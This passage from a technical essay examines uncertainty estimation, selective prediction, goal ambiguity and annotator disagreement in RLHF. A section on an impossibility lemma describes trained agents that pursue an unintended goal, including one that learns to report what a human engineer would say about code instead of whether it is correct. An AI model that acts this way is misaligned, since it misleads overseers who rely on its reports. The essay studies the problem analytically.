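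A learner that knows the noise variance but not the line can estimate the line from examples. Then $A(x)=v(x)$, and $E(x)$ is the remaining variance in the height of the line at $x$. Franc and Paplham plot the result for ten examples, with a threshold of 2 on $T$ and 1 on $E$. The noise variance alone exceeds 2 wherever $x$ is above about −1.1, so under the threshold on $T$ the learner abstains on about 87% of inputs, however many examples it has.

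A rough calculation shows how different the threshold on $E$ is. If the ten training inputs are spread like a standard normal distribution, the noise variance is about 2.66 for all of them and the prior has little influence, then

$$E(x)\approx\frac{2.66}{10}(1+x^2)$$

This is below 1 for $x$ between about −1.7 and 1.7, or roughly 90% of inputs. At $x=0$ the learner answers although its expected squared error is about 2.9, because even someone who knew the true line would have an expected squared error of 2.66. Far from the data it abstains, even at $x=-8$, where the noise is lowest. With more examples, $E$ shrinks and the learner answers over a wider region, but $T$ can't fall below the noise.

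Franc and Paplham also ran a simulation with cubic curves in place of straight lines, averaging over 3,000 trials at each of several training-set sizes. They compared rules based on total uncertainty $T$, on expected regret and on the noise estimated from a single fitted curve. Ranking inputs by expected regret gave the lowest regret at every size. With few examples, the total-uncertainty rule did almost as well, because most of the total uncertainty was epistemic. With many examples, it did no better than the noise-only rule.

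This result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because the simulation drew the curves from the same prior that the learner used and scored the rules by regret, the quantity that the winning rule minimizes. If the simulation had scored the rules by ordinary loss, the threshold on $T$ would have been best. Franc and Paplham leave applications to real data, which require heavy approximation, to later work.

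### Limiting risk and regret together

A hospital might want to limit both the errors its software makes and the errors a specialist would have avoided. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* derives the rule that maximizes coverage while keeping average risk at most $r$ and average regret at most $\gamma$. Here $A$ and $E$ are calculated from the true probabilities instead of averaged over the learner's hypotheses.

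The derivation puts a price on each limit. Let $\nu_r$ be the price of a unit of risk and $\nu_\gamma$ the price of a unit of regret. Answering an input adds to coverage but uses up some of both allowances, so the best predictor answers wherever $\nu_r T+\nu_\gamma E$ is at most some constant. Substituting $T=A+E$ gives

$$\nu_r A+(\nu_r+\nu_\gamma)E\le\text{constant}$$

Dividing by $2\nu_r+\nu_\gamma$ makes the two weights add up to 1:

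$$(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x)\le\tau,\qquad\lambda=\frac{\nu_r+\nu_\gamma}{2\nu_r+\nu_\gamma}$$

The Lagrange multipliers can't be negative, so $\lambda$ lies between 1/2 and 1. If only the limit on risk matters, $\nu_\gamma$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 1/2, so the rule is a threshold on $T$. If only the limit on regret matters, $\lambda$ is 1 and the rule is a threshold on $E$. Noise never gets more weight than regret because regret is part of the risk, so rejecting an input with high regret helps to meet both limits. Rejecting a noisy input helps only with the limit on risk.

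Minimizing the risk or the regret at a fixed coverage leads to the same family of rules. The theorem assumes that ties at the threshold have zero probability, but ties are common under zero-one loss because the regret is exactly zero wherever the predictor picks the most likely label. The best rule may then have to answer some of the tied inputs at random.

Two photographs from the same paper illustrate the effect of $\lambda$ under log loss. One is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and the classifier correctly gives each a probability of 0.5, so $A$ is 0.69 nats and $E$ is 0. The other certainly shows a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so $A$ is 0 and $E$ is 0.60 nats. At $\lambda=1/2$, the cat-or-dog photograph has the higher score, so the predictor rejects it first. When $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.54, the predictor rejects the cat photograph first.

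### Why novelty is a different target

Researchers often test estimates of epistemic uncertainty by novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection. The detector has to separate inputs like those in training from inputs that come from somewhere else. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the density of the familiar inputs and $p_{\text{out}}$ that of the novel ones, the best score is their ratio:

$$g(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

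By a classical result of Neyman and Pearson, no other score catches more novel inputs at the same rate of false alarms.

This ratio depends on neither the labels nor the loss. Suppose the tank photographs in the training set include no snow. A detector designed on the assumption that novel inputs include snow would flag a Soviet tank in a sunny snowfield, even though both hypotheses label it correctly and the regret is zero. The ratio also stays the same when the learner gets more examples from the training distribution, but expected regret normally falls.

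Some predictors have to reject novel inputs and also avoid errors on familiar ones. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that the best score for this combined task is

$$s(x)=r(x)+\frac{\alpha\kappa}{1-\alpha}\,g(x)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the expected loss on a familiar input, $\kappa$ is the share of familiar inputs the predictor must accept, and $\alpha<1$ is the relative penalty for accepting a novel input. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.9$, the ratio $g(x)$ has a weight of 0.9. An input with $r=0.1$ and $g=0.5$ then scores 0.55, and one with $r=0.4$ and $g=0.1$ scores 0.49, so the predictor rejects the first input before the second.

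They also prove that no algorithm can reliably approach the best rule from familiar data alone without further assumptions, because those data contain no information about where novel inputs will come from. Their method adds unlabeled inputs, some familiar and some novel, which a developer could collect by recording what the predictor receives in use.

Choosing examples to label requires a different score from expected error or expected regret. The most useful label is the one that most reduces the retrained model's error over all inputs. An input unlike any other may have high regret, but labeling it improves few other predictions. An input can therefore be a poor choice to label even when the predictor was right to abstain on it.

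*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* compares these targets in an artificial regression problem where all the true values are known. The curve oscillates rapidly in one region, training data are scarce in another, and noise is high in a third. Each score selects its highest-ranked 20% of inputs. The overlap between two selections, measured as the number of inputs in both divided by the number in either, is 0.26 for high risk and high regret, and at most 0.01 for high risk and novelty.

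### Fourteen methods on images with repeated labels

Measuring regret on real data is hard because most datasets have one label per input, which doesn't reveal the true probabilities. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) raises the more fundamental objection that epistemic uncertainty has no "ground truth", because it is not a property of the data or of the process that generates them. *DEUP* (2021) argues for using excess risk as the measure of epistemic uncertainty, and warns against relying on disagreement between hypotheses when the model class is wrong, because all the hypotheses may then agree on a bad answer.

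*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* avoids part of this difficulty by scoring each estimate against a particular predictor's actual regret, which can be calculated once the true probabilities are known. The benchmark uses the share of human annotators who chose each label in place of those probabilities. The CIFAR-10H dataset has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Eight other datasets, from a collection called DCIC, include images of plankton and trees, and APPA-REAL has people's guesses at the ages of faces.

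The benchmark covers fourteen methods, plus a fifteenth on DCIC. They include ensembles of several networks and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to get varying predictions. The benchmark ranks the methods by how well their epistemic estimates perform on each task, then compares the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the methods rank in the same order on two tasks, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

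| Task compared with ordering inputs by regret | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering inputs by risk | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Detecting novel inputs | 0.18 and 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 and 0.47 |
| Choosing inputs to label | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

Where there are two numbers, the first is for novel images that resemble the training images and the second is for very different ones. The rankings of the methods from two runs of the regret task had a correlation of 0.93, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the low values on CIFAR-10H. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), also found that no estimator suited every task, but it did not test regret.

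Individual methods' rankings varied widely between tasks. DDU, which measures how unusual an image's internal features are, was on average the best novelty detector on DCIC but ranked fourteenth of fifteen at ordering images by regret. A method can also order images well and still have high regret. Evidential networks ordered the CIFAR-10H images best under log loss, but had the highest actual regret of the fourteen methods when averaged over all levels of coverage.

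The benchmark also tested labeling the inputs with the highest true regret. On DCIC, this did about as well as random choice or worse, and standard scores from the same network did better in 79 of 81 comparisons. On APPA-REAL, it beat random choice, but when training used all the annotators' guesses, ten of the fourteen methods did better still with their own estimates.

The close agreement between risk and regret comes from the data and the networks, so the choice between $T$ and $E$ may matter more in other settings. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the risk, so both put the images in nearly the same order. When the networks for DCIC learned from the annotators' full distributions instead of one label per image, regret's median share of the risk fell from 59% to 37%. On one set of tree photographs, the correlation between the two rankings of methods was only 0.25.

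Current methods are also poor at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For 13 of the 14 methods tested on CIFAR-10H under log loss, the aleatoric estimate ranked the images by regret better than the epistemic estimate did, though often only slightly. On the two DCIC datasets where risk and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal rules than its best single estimate did. A developer who sets a threshold on a network's epistemic score may therefore not be applying the regret rule.

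### What annotators' disagreement measures

The accuracy of the benchmark's numbers depends on how well the annotators' labels approximate the true probabilities. With fifty labels, an estimated probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, so some of the measured regret is sampling error. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) asks how many people such a reference needs and how to choose them. Which people are chosen can matter more than how many. A thousand people who know nothing about tanks might split evenly over a sharp photograph that any expert could label. The benchmark would record their disagreement as label noise, although it comes from their ignorance.

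The measured regret combines errors from a limited model class, imperfect training and too few examples, because it compares each network with the best possible answer under the annotators' distribution. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* calls this combined regret "operational" epistemic uncertainty and doesn't separate its parts. The study used one network architecture per dataset and three training runs, or five on APPA-REAL. On a small set of medical scans, two runs ranked the methods in unrelated orders.

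The benchmark measured regret only on images from the same datasets as the training images. It could test whether a method flagged novel images, but not how much regret an answer would have caused, because none of the labels the networks could give was correct for those images. A Soviet tank under cloud, by contrast, has a correct label, so regret could be measured for it.

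## Which kind of uncertainty is goal ambiguity?

An image of a Soviet tank under cloud has a correct label because experts agree on what counts as a Soviet tank. A goal has a correct interpretation only if someone intends something definite. If the designer of the maze-running mouse wants it to reach the cheese, every maze has a right action, and the uncertainty comes only from the training data. If the designer never considered what the mouse should do when the cheese moves, or if two designers want different things, there may be no single right action to learn.

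### One intention and several surviving goals

Taylor and colleagues call the problem of training a system to detect and report new inputs whose labels the training data largely fail to determine "inductive ambiguity identification". The system should then query the user, but "only when necessary". The problem covers goals as well as labels, since training data can also leave the correct reward function unspecified.

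If the designer has one definite intention, goal ambiguity is disagreement between hypotheses. Suppose the cheese was always in the top-left corner during training, and the mouse now enters a maze with the cheese at the bottom right. The designer wants the mouse to go to the cheese, so the right action is certain. Chow's rule with the true probabilities would never abstain in this maze, however small the penalty for abstaining. A learner that gives equal weight to "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" has only epistemic uncertainty, as with the Soviet tank under cloud.

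A method that estimates only label noise will therefore miss goal ambiguity, even if its estimates are accurate. The learner needs some record of the alternatives, most obviously a list of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues also consider a system with a single joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Such a system might give even odds of "Soviet" or "American" for both a Soviet tank under cloud and an American tank in sun. If an expert labeled the first photograph "Soviet", the system would become certain that the second was "American". If both photographs were merely blurred, a label for one would leave the other at even odds. The dependence between answers can therefore show goal ambiguity, as disagreement between hypotheses would. Taylor and colleagues expect that useful guarantees may be possible if the joint distribution gives some weight to a good one, but reasoning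 with the full distribution would be intractable.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Suppose two objectives give the same answer on every input that can occur in training but different answers on 40% of the inputs in deployment. One of them is the intended objective, and all the labels are correct. Both objectives fit the training data, whether it contains ten examples or ten million.

If only these two objectives survive, a learner that answers only where all surviving hypotheses agree will answer every training input but only 60% of deployment inputs. Any other surviving objectives could lower this coverage but not raise it. If the learner picked one of the two objectives and always answered, it would be wrong on either none of the deployment inputs or 40% of them, and no one could tell which from its training record.

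The guarantee against errors still holds under this change of distribution, but the coverage guarantee doesn't. For two hypotheses and a failure probability of 0.05, El-Yaniv and Wiener's lower bound on coverage after $m$ examples is about $1-4.4/m$, which is above 0.99 when $m$ is 1,000. This bound is correct for new inputs from the training distribution but far too high for deployment.

If neither objective is the intended one, the learner can make errors too. Suppose the true goal differs from both on a further 10% of deployment inputs, where the two agree. The learner would answer on 60% of inputs, and one in six of its answers would be wrong. Taylor and colleagues mention an extension of KWIK learning that handles some such cases, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses.

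If even a few training inputs distinguished the two objectives, a learner could eliminate the wrong one after seeing a single such input. The table gives the number of random training examples the learner needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| Share of training inputs that distinguish the objectives | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 40%, as in deployment | 6 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
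| None | No number is enough |

A developer can't always include the right inputs in advance, because using the system may create them. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, the Soviets learn that the tank classifier is in use and start to disguise their tanks as American ones.

This example also tests the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman and many others use. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that "reducible" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how the learner will gather data. They measure uncertainty after $n$ examples by the expected loss of the best available action $a_n^*$, where $z$ is the unknown quantity:

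$$h_n=\mathbb{E}[\ell(a_n^*,z)]$$

If $\pi$ is the policy for gathering data, the reducible part is the expected fall in this quantity with unlimited further data:

$$h_n-\mathbb{E}_\pi[h_\infty]$$

On a distinguishing input, a learner with equal weights on the two objectives has $h_n=1/2$. If $\pi$ collects more inputs from the training distribution, $h_\infty$ is also 1/2, so none of the uncertainty is reducible. If $\pi$ collects one label for a distinguishing input, $h_\infty$ is zero, so all of the uncertainty is reducible.

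Under the reducibility definition, goal ambiguity would be aleatoric for a developer who only collects more of the same data, although chance plays no part in it. It is better to say separately that the uncertainty is epistemic, because it concerns which objective is intended, and that data from the original source can't reduce it. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend giving up the aleatoric-epistemic view, which they think has too few terms for the quantities researchers want to discuss. They acknowledge that the choice of $\pi$ stops mattering under strict conditions, including a correct model, exact updating and samples throughout the input space. Goal ambiguity violates the last condition, since the training data doesn't include the inputs that matter.

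### What the impossibility lemma proves

Friedl and colleagues define goal-environment ambiguity in terms of entire training distributions, so sample size doesn't enter into it. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ another objective, and $\mathcal S$ the set of training distributions. The environment is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if

$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal S$$

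Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy. The two objectives may assign different values to the same outcome, as long as the same policies are best under both. In a second definition, $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from $U$ if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ is very poor when measured by $U$.

Their lemma applies to any training method that might output any agent that acts optimally throughout training. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, such a method may produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ in new situations. The proof constructs the agent:

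1. Take an agent that acts optimally for $\tilde U$ under every distribution, including those outside training.
2. Under each training distribution, its policy is also optimal for $U$, because the two objectives have the same optimal policies there. The training method may therefore output this agent.
3. Under the distribution where the objectives diverge, the agent still acts optimally for $\tilde U$, so it does very badly by the standard of $U$.

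The lemma proves that this outcome is possible but gives no probability for it. Training methods favor some solutions over others, and the favored one may be right or wrong. Taylor and colleagues expect classifiers to find very simple boundaries, such as one based on brightness.

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer, all of which are right. Both "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit these labels, but the two objectives diverge on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Unlike the user in the tank parable, who can supply the missing label, the engineer would give the wrong label for exactly the inputs that distinguish the objectives, so asking the engineer would favor the wrong objective.

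Mistakes in the training labels can have the same effect. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one type of bug, which occurs in 2% of the training programs. The objective "say whether the code is correct" then conflicts with 2% of the labels, while "say what the engineer would say" fits them all. The data are no longer ambiguous, and more data would make the learner more certain of the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's mistakes are learnable in this way, every agent that is optimal in training imitates the evaluator. If the mistakes are unpredictable, the agent may still do best by reporting what it believes.

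### When the goal comes from people who disagree

Many of the goals for language models come from people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of such choices, MultiPref (10,000 comparisons) and HelpSteer2 (12,000). Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where every preference was slight. They had strong preferences for opposite answers in 11% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

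They then read samples of these cases to find the causes. Answer length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and underspecified requests contributed to 20% and 22%. Factual errors and other faults in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. In another, the user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, while the other printed a command prompt for the user's input.

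Such a split could be label noise, or it could hide two definite goals, such as "be thorough" and "be brief". *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. The votes alone often can't separate them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this with a simple model in which each annotator has a stable type $Z$. A response is $+1$ for the first answer, $-1$ for the second and 0 for no preference, and $m(Z)$ is the average response of someone of that type. Three quantities describe a comparison:

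$$\mu=\mathbb{E}[m(Z)],\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Var}(m(Z)),\qquad \alpha=P(\text{no preference})$$

The average preference is $\mu$, and $\tau$ measures lasting differences between people. If annotators have to choose, and those without a preference toss a fair coin, the first answer gets a share of $(1+\mu)/2$ of the votes. The votes therefore reveal $\mu$ but not $\tau$ or $\alpha$. An even split is compatible with three very different populations:

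| Population | Two people differ | One person differs when asked again | "No preference", if available | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% | Treat as noise |
| Half always prefer one answer, half the other | 50% | 0% | 0% | Personalize |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% | Ask further or abstain |

Asking the same person twice separates the second population from the others, and a "no preference" button identifies the third. For mixed cases, Saravanan and Kota's group also give a formula in which $\tau/2$ equals the rate at which two people differ minus the rate at which one person differs from their own earlier answer. Suppose half the annotators choose the long answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Two random annotators differ in 50% of cases, and one annotator contradicts their own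 earlier answer in 18%, so $\tau$ is 0.64. Most of the disagreement is then between people with fairly stable preferences.

A split vote is therefore noise if people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other and rarely choose "no preference", but it reflects definite goals that differ between people if each person repeats their own answers. A predictor that sees only the request and the two answers faces even odds in both cases, so under Chow's rule it should abstain whenever the penalty for abstaining is below 1/2. But if the population consists of two stable camps, adding the user's identity to the input removes the noise. The predictor is then uncertain only about which camp the user belongs to, and asking one question may settle that.

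Repeating questions requires many more answers, though. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee of 95% reliability requires about 15,300 ordinary votes, 3,800 repeated pairs and 240 votes with a "no preference" button for a single comparison where $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are each 0.2 away from the cutoffs for choosing a response. Their simulations needed only 512 ordinary votes, at most 64 repeated pairs and at most 64 votes with the button per comparison, but the simulated populations matched the model exactly. Zhang and colleagues studied datasets with three to five annotators per comparison. Their explanations of the disagreements are plausible, but without repeated answers, the researchers can't establish that the preferences are stable.

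### Hidden context and missing preferences

Repeated answers can also mislead if a person's preference depends on something the data don't record. Suppose a user always wants short answers on a phone and long ones at a desk, and uses each half the time. The user's repeated answers look random if the dataset doesn't record the device, but recording it makes the right answer certain in every case. Hendrickx and colleagues similarly note that overlapping classes may indicate missing features. A developer who finds noisy preferences should therefore check whether some simple context would explain them.

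The opposite mistake is also possible, because annotators can answer consistently while interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Each would give the same answers if asked again, so $\tau$ would be high, but they might agree completely if the instructions were clearer. It would then be better to rewrite the instructions than to personalize the model, which would preserve the misunderstanding.

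Some annotators may have no preference until someone asks. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where one person rated the same exchange more than once and gave ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". They classified 25 of the cases as responses with no underlying preference and 14 as preferences the annotator constructed on the spot. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common such responses are overall. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 16.7% of paired ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100 for harm, and an equivalent request as 0.

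If a person has no settled preference, there may be no true objective for the learner to discover. Expected regret then has no clear meaning, because it compares the learner with a predictor that knows the true objective. Asking the user can still be useful, but the answer partly creates the goal, and different wording might have created another. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some unstable preferences are usable. If someone chooses one answer in 75% of contexts, a learner can treat this as a weak preference, and under Chow's rule it would answer whenever the penalty for abstaining is at least 0.25.

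Unstable answers don't necessarily cancel out, however. In PluriHarms, annotators who were more inconsistent rated harm about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce better reward models.

### What reward-model uncertainty measures

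Researchers who estimate uncertainty in reward models often treat disagreement among annotators as aleatoric and disagreement among models as epistemic. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does this with a group of networks and several reward annotations for each action, and also interprets high variance among the annotations as a sign of ambiguity in the underlying objective. But annotator disagreement and goal ambiguity can occur separately. If the cheese is away from the corner, annotators who all want the mouse to reach the cheese will give the same ratings, so their variance is zero even though the two goals diverge there. Two camps of annotators with definite but different goals produce high variance even if the learner knows both goals perfectly.

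*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods that put an interval around each predicted reward. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$p(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Suppose two answers have equal predicted rewards. If each reward is uncertain by 0.05 either way, the probability that a voter prefers the first answer lies between 0.475 and 0.525. If each is uncertain by 1.5, it lies between about 0.05 and 0.95, and more votes are needed. The narrow interval means the model has a good estimate of the average vote, but all three populations in the table above would produce the same estimate, so the narrow interval doesn't justify treating the split as noise.

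The output of a standard reward model may not show that annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that these models predicted similar reward differences whether annotators disagreed or largely agreed on a comparison, even when training included every annotator's vote instead of only the majority's. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards were better at identifying the contested comparisons.

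### Ambiguities that don't matter

A learner that keeps every objective consistent with its data will find ambiguity almost everywhere. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that learns what is valuable from examples of happy people, rated high, and suffering people, rated low. The examples don't settle whether a happy-looking machine without a brain would be just as valuable, or whether the wind or the elevation matters. Soares describes such a system spending its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, with the programmers losing interest long before it asks whether brains are necessary.

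The problem grows quickly with the number of features that never vary in training. Suppose there are ten, including wind, elevation and the presence of brains. The intended goal may or may not require each feature to keep its training value, so $2^{10}=1{,}024$ objectives fit the data. If each feature changes independently in 10% of deployment cases, all ten stay the same in only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of cases. A learner that acts only when all the objectives agree abstains on the other 65%. If only the presence of brains matters, abstaining on 10% would have been enough. Asking one question about each feature would resolve the ambiguity in this example, but with 10,000 features in random order, the learner would ask about 5,000 questions on average before reaching the one about brains.

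Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or giving the system a model of its operators. A good model of people might be enough for the system to infer that they care more about brains than about breezes. This would remove many pointless questions, but the system would then depend on the model. If the model wrongly treats a feature as irrelevant, training data in which that feature never varies can't correct the mistake.

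Other ambiguities concern things people do care about but don't affect what the system should do. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that a measure of uncertainty should be derived from the decision it will inform and the losses that decision can cause. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* likewise concludes that researchers must state which decision an estimate should support. For an agent with several possible goals, this means comparing the best actions under each goal and the loss from choosing wrongly. In the table, an agent gives two objectives equal weight and can ask the user, which incurs a penalty of 1.

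| Values of actions A and B under objective 1 | Values under objective 2 | Lowest expected regret | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 6 and 5 | 0 | Take A |
| 10 and 9.8 | 9.8 and 10 | 0.1 | Take either |
| 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 5 | Ask |

In the first row, the objectives give very different values, but A is best under both. In the second, each objective has a different best action, so a learner that required unanimity would abstain, even though a wrong choice would lose only 0.2. Asking a question is justified only in the third row. Friedl and colleagues use a definition of substantial divergence that makes a similar distinction, because it excludes objectives whose optimal policies are never very poor by the intended standard.

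This is difficult to apply to goals because the losses depend on the goal, which the learner doesn't know. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the right loss can be hard to determine, and mention treating it as random. The table does this by averaging over two objectives, which requires a common scale. If the values under objective 2 in the last row were 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 10, B would still be better under that objective, but the lowest expected regret would fall from 5 to 0.5 and the agent would take A without asking. Multiplying an objective by a positive constant never changes its optimal policies, so training that reveals only which policies are best can't determine the scale.

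## Why can a model stay confident where the possible goals diverge?

A confidence threshold relies on the probability that one trained model assigns to its top answer. Training selects one of the hypotheses that fit the data, and the probability reflects how strongly that hypothesis favors the answer. It doesn't measure how many other hypotheses fit equally well or what they would predict. A model that has learned the wrong goal can therefore be as confident as it was in training, even on an input where the possible goals lead to different answers.

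### A model with two features

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to produce this failure. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds the results to get a score $z$, called the logit. It then turns the logit into a probability for label 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=w_a a+w_b b$$

Let $a$ be the intended feature, which is either +1 or −1. The correct label is 1 when $a=+1$ and 0 when $a=-1$. Let $b$ be a proxy that is either +3 or −3 and has the same sign as $a$ in every training example. In the tank parable, $a$ would be the shape of the tank and $b$ the brightness of the picture. The only inputs $(a,b)$ in the training set are then $(1,3)$, with label 1, and $(-1,-3)$, with label 0.

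Gradient descent trains the model by changing the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the log loss fastest. For one example with label $y$, that direction is $(y-p)(a,b)$. This is $(1-p)(1,3)$ for the input $(1,3)$ and $-p(-1,-3)$, or $p(1,3)$, for the input $(-1,-3)$. Every step therefore points along $(1,3)$, so if both weights start at zero, $w_b$ is always three times $w_a$, however many examples there are.

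Suppose training stops at the weights $(1,3)$. The logit for the training input $(1,3)$ is $1+9=10$, which gives the correct label a probability of 99.995%. On the distinguishing input $a=+1$, $b=-3$, the correct label is still 1, but the logit is $1-9=-8$, so the model gives label 0 a probability of 99.97%. More training makes the model more confident in the wrong label. If it doubles both weights, the logit becomes $-16$.

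The model follows the proxy only because the proxy's values are larger. If the designer had recorded the proxy in units nine times as large, $b$ would be ±1/3, and gradient descent would reach a training logit of 10 with the weights $(9,3)$. On the distinguishing input the logit would be $9-1=8$, so the model would be 99.97% confident in the intended answer, the same confidence it has in the wrong answer when training favors the proxy.

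With the original units, any weights that satisfy $w_a+3w_b=10$ fit the training data exactly as well as $(1,3)$:

| Weights $(w_a,w_b)$ | Training logit | Logit at $a=+1$, $b=-3$ | Probability of the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,3)$ | 10 | −8 | 0.03% |
| $(4,2)$ | 10 | −2 | 12% |
| $(5,5/3)$ | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| $(7,1)$ | 10 | 4 | 98% |
| $(10,0)$ | 10 | 10 | 99.995% |

Averaging the probabilities from the top and bottom rows gives about 50% on the distinguishing input and 99.995% on the training inputs. A threshold of 90% on the average would accept the training inputs and reject the distinguishing one.

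How far averaging lowers the confidence depends on which weights go into the average. Let $L=w_a+3w_b$ be the training logit and let $u=3w_a-w_b$. The logit on the distinguishing input is then

$$w_a-3w_b=-0.8L+0.6u$$

The training data determine $L$ but provide no information about $u$, and gradient descent starting from zero leaves $u$ at zero. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and the data fix $L$ at 10. Its average confidence in the wrong answer is about 99.8% if $s=1$, 80% if $s=5$ and 66% if $s=10$. This confidence stays above 50% for every $s$ because the prior favors small weights, and $(1,3)$ are the smallest weights that give a training logit of 10.

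Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, observed something similar in neural networks. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and colored the training images by class, so that color alone could identify the class. They trained three networks on these images, then tested them on ordinary images of zeros, a digit absent from the training data. When all or nearly all the training images had the color cue, the networks assigned most of the zeros to different classes, each with near certainty. Any one of them would have passed a confidence threshold, and only comparing them revealed a problem. Networks trained without the color cue varied much more in both confidence and disagreement.

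A zero has no correct label among the three classes, so this experiment tests novelty more than ambiguity about the goal. Wimmer and colleagues also warn that the networks may all learn the same shortcut and so not disagree. When the cue was a single colored pixel in every training image, the networks started to agree again as training went on. The logistic model shows how this can happen. If several copies start from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, $u$ keeps its small starting value in each copy, and nearly all of them give the wrong answer on the distinguishing input with almost complete confidence, with a logit within 0.4 of −8.

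### Why calibration on familiar data doesn't help

On new inputs from the training distribution, the logistic model is 99.995% confident and always right. A developer who checks its calibration on these inputs would find it, if anything, slightly underconfident, so temperature scaling fitted to them would raise its confidence further. If 40% of deployment inputs are distinguishing ones, the model's accuracy falls to 60% while its confidence stays above 99.9%.

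*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee that helps to explain the failure. If every question has exactly one right answer and the model's average log loss is low, a confident prediction is probably right, because a confident error has a high loss. In the logistic example, each confident error has a loss of about 8 nats, so the share of such errors can't be more than the average loss divided by 8. On the training distribution, the average loss is 0.000045, which limits confident errors to about 6 in a million. In deployment, the average loss is 3.2, and the limit rises to 40%. The guarantee is correct in both settings, but a developer who has only familiar data can calculate only the first limit.

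Nor can temperature scaling change which inputs a two-label classifier rejects first. Dividing the logit by a temperature $T$ gives a confidence of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|/T}}$$

After temperature scaling, confidence still rises with $|z|$ for every positive $T$, so an input with a logit of −8 always ranks below one with a logit of 10. Rabanser and Papernot note that histogram binning, another calibration method, can make the ranking worse because it replaces all the scores in a range with one value, creating ties between inputs that were previously ordered.

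With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one input has scores of 2, 0 and 0, and another has scores of 1.6, 0 and −10. At $T=1$ the model's confidence is 0.79 on the first input and 0.83 on the second. At $T=0.5$ the values are 0.965 and 0.961, so the order reverses. But the new order still comes from one trained model's scores, which temperature scaling rescales without adding information about what another hypothesis would predict.

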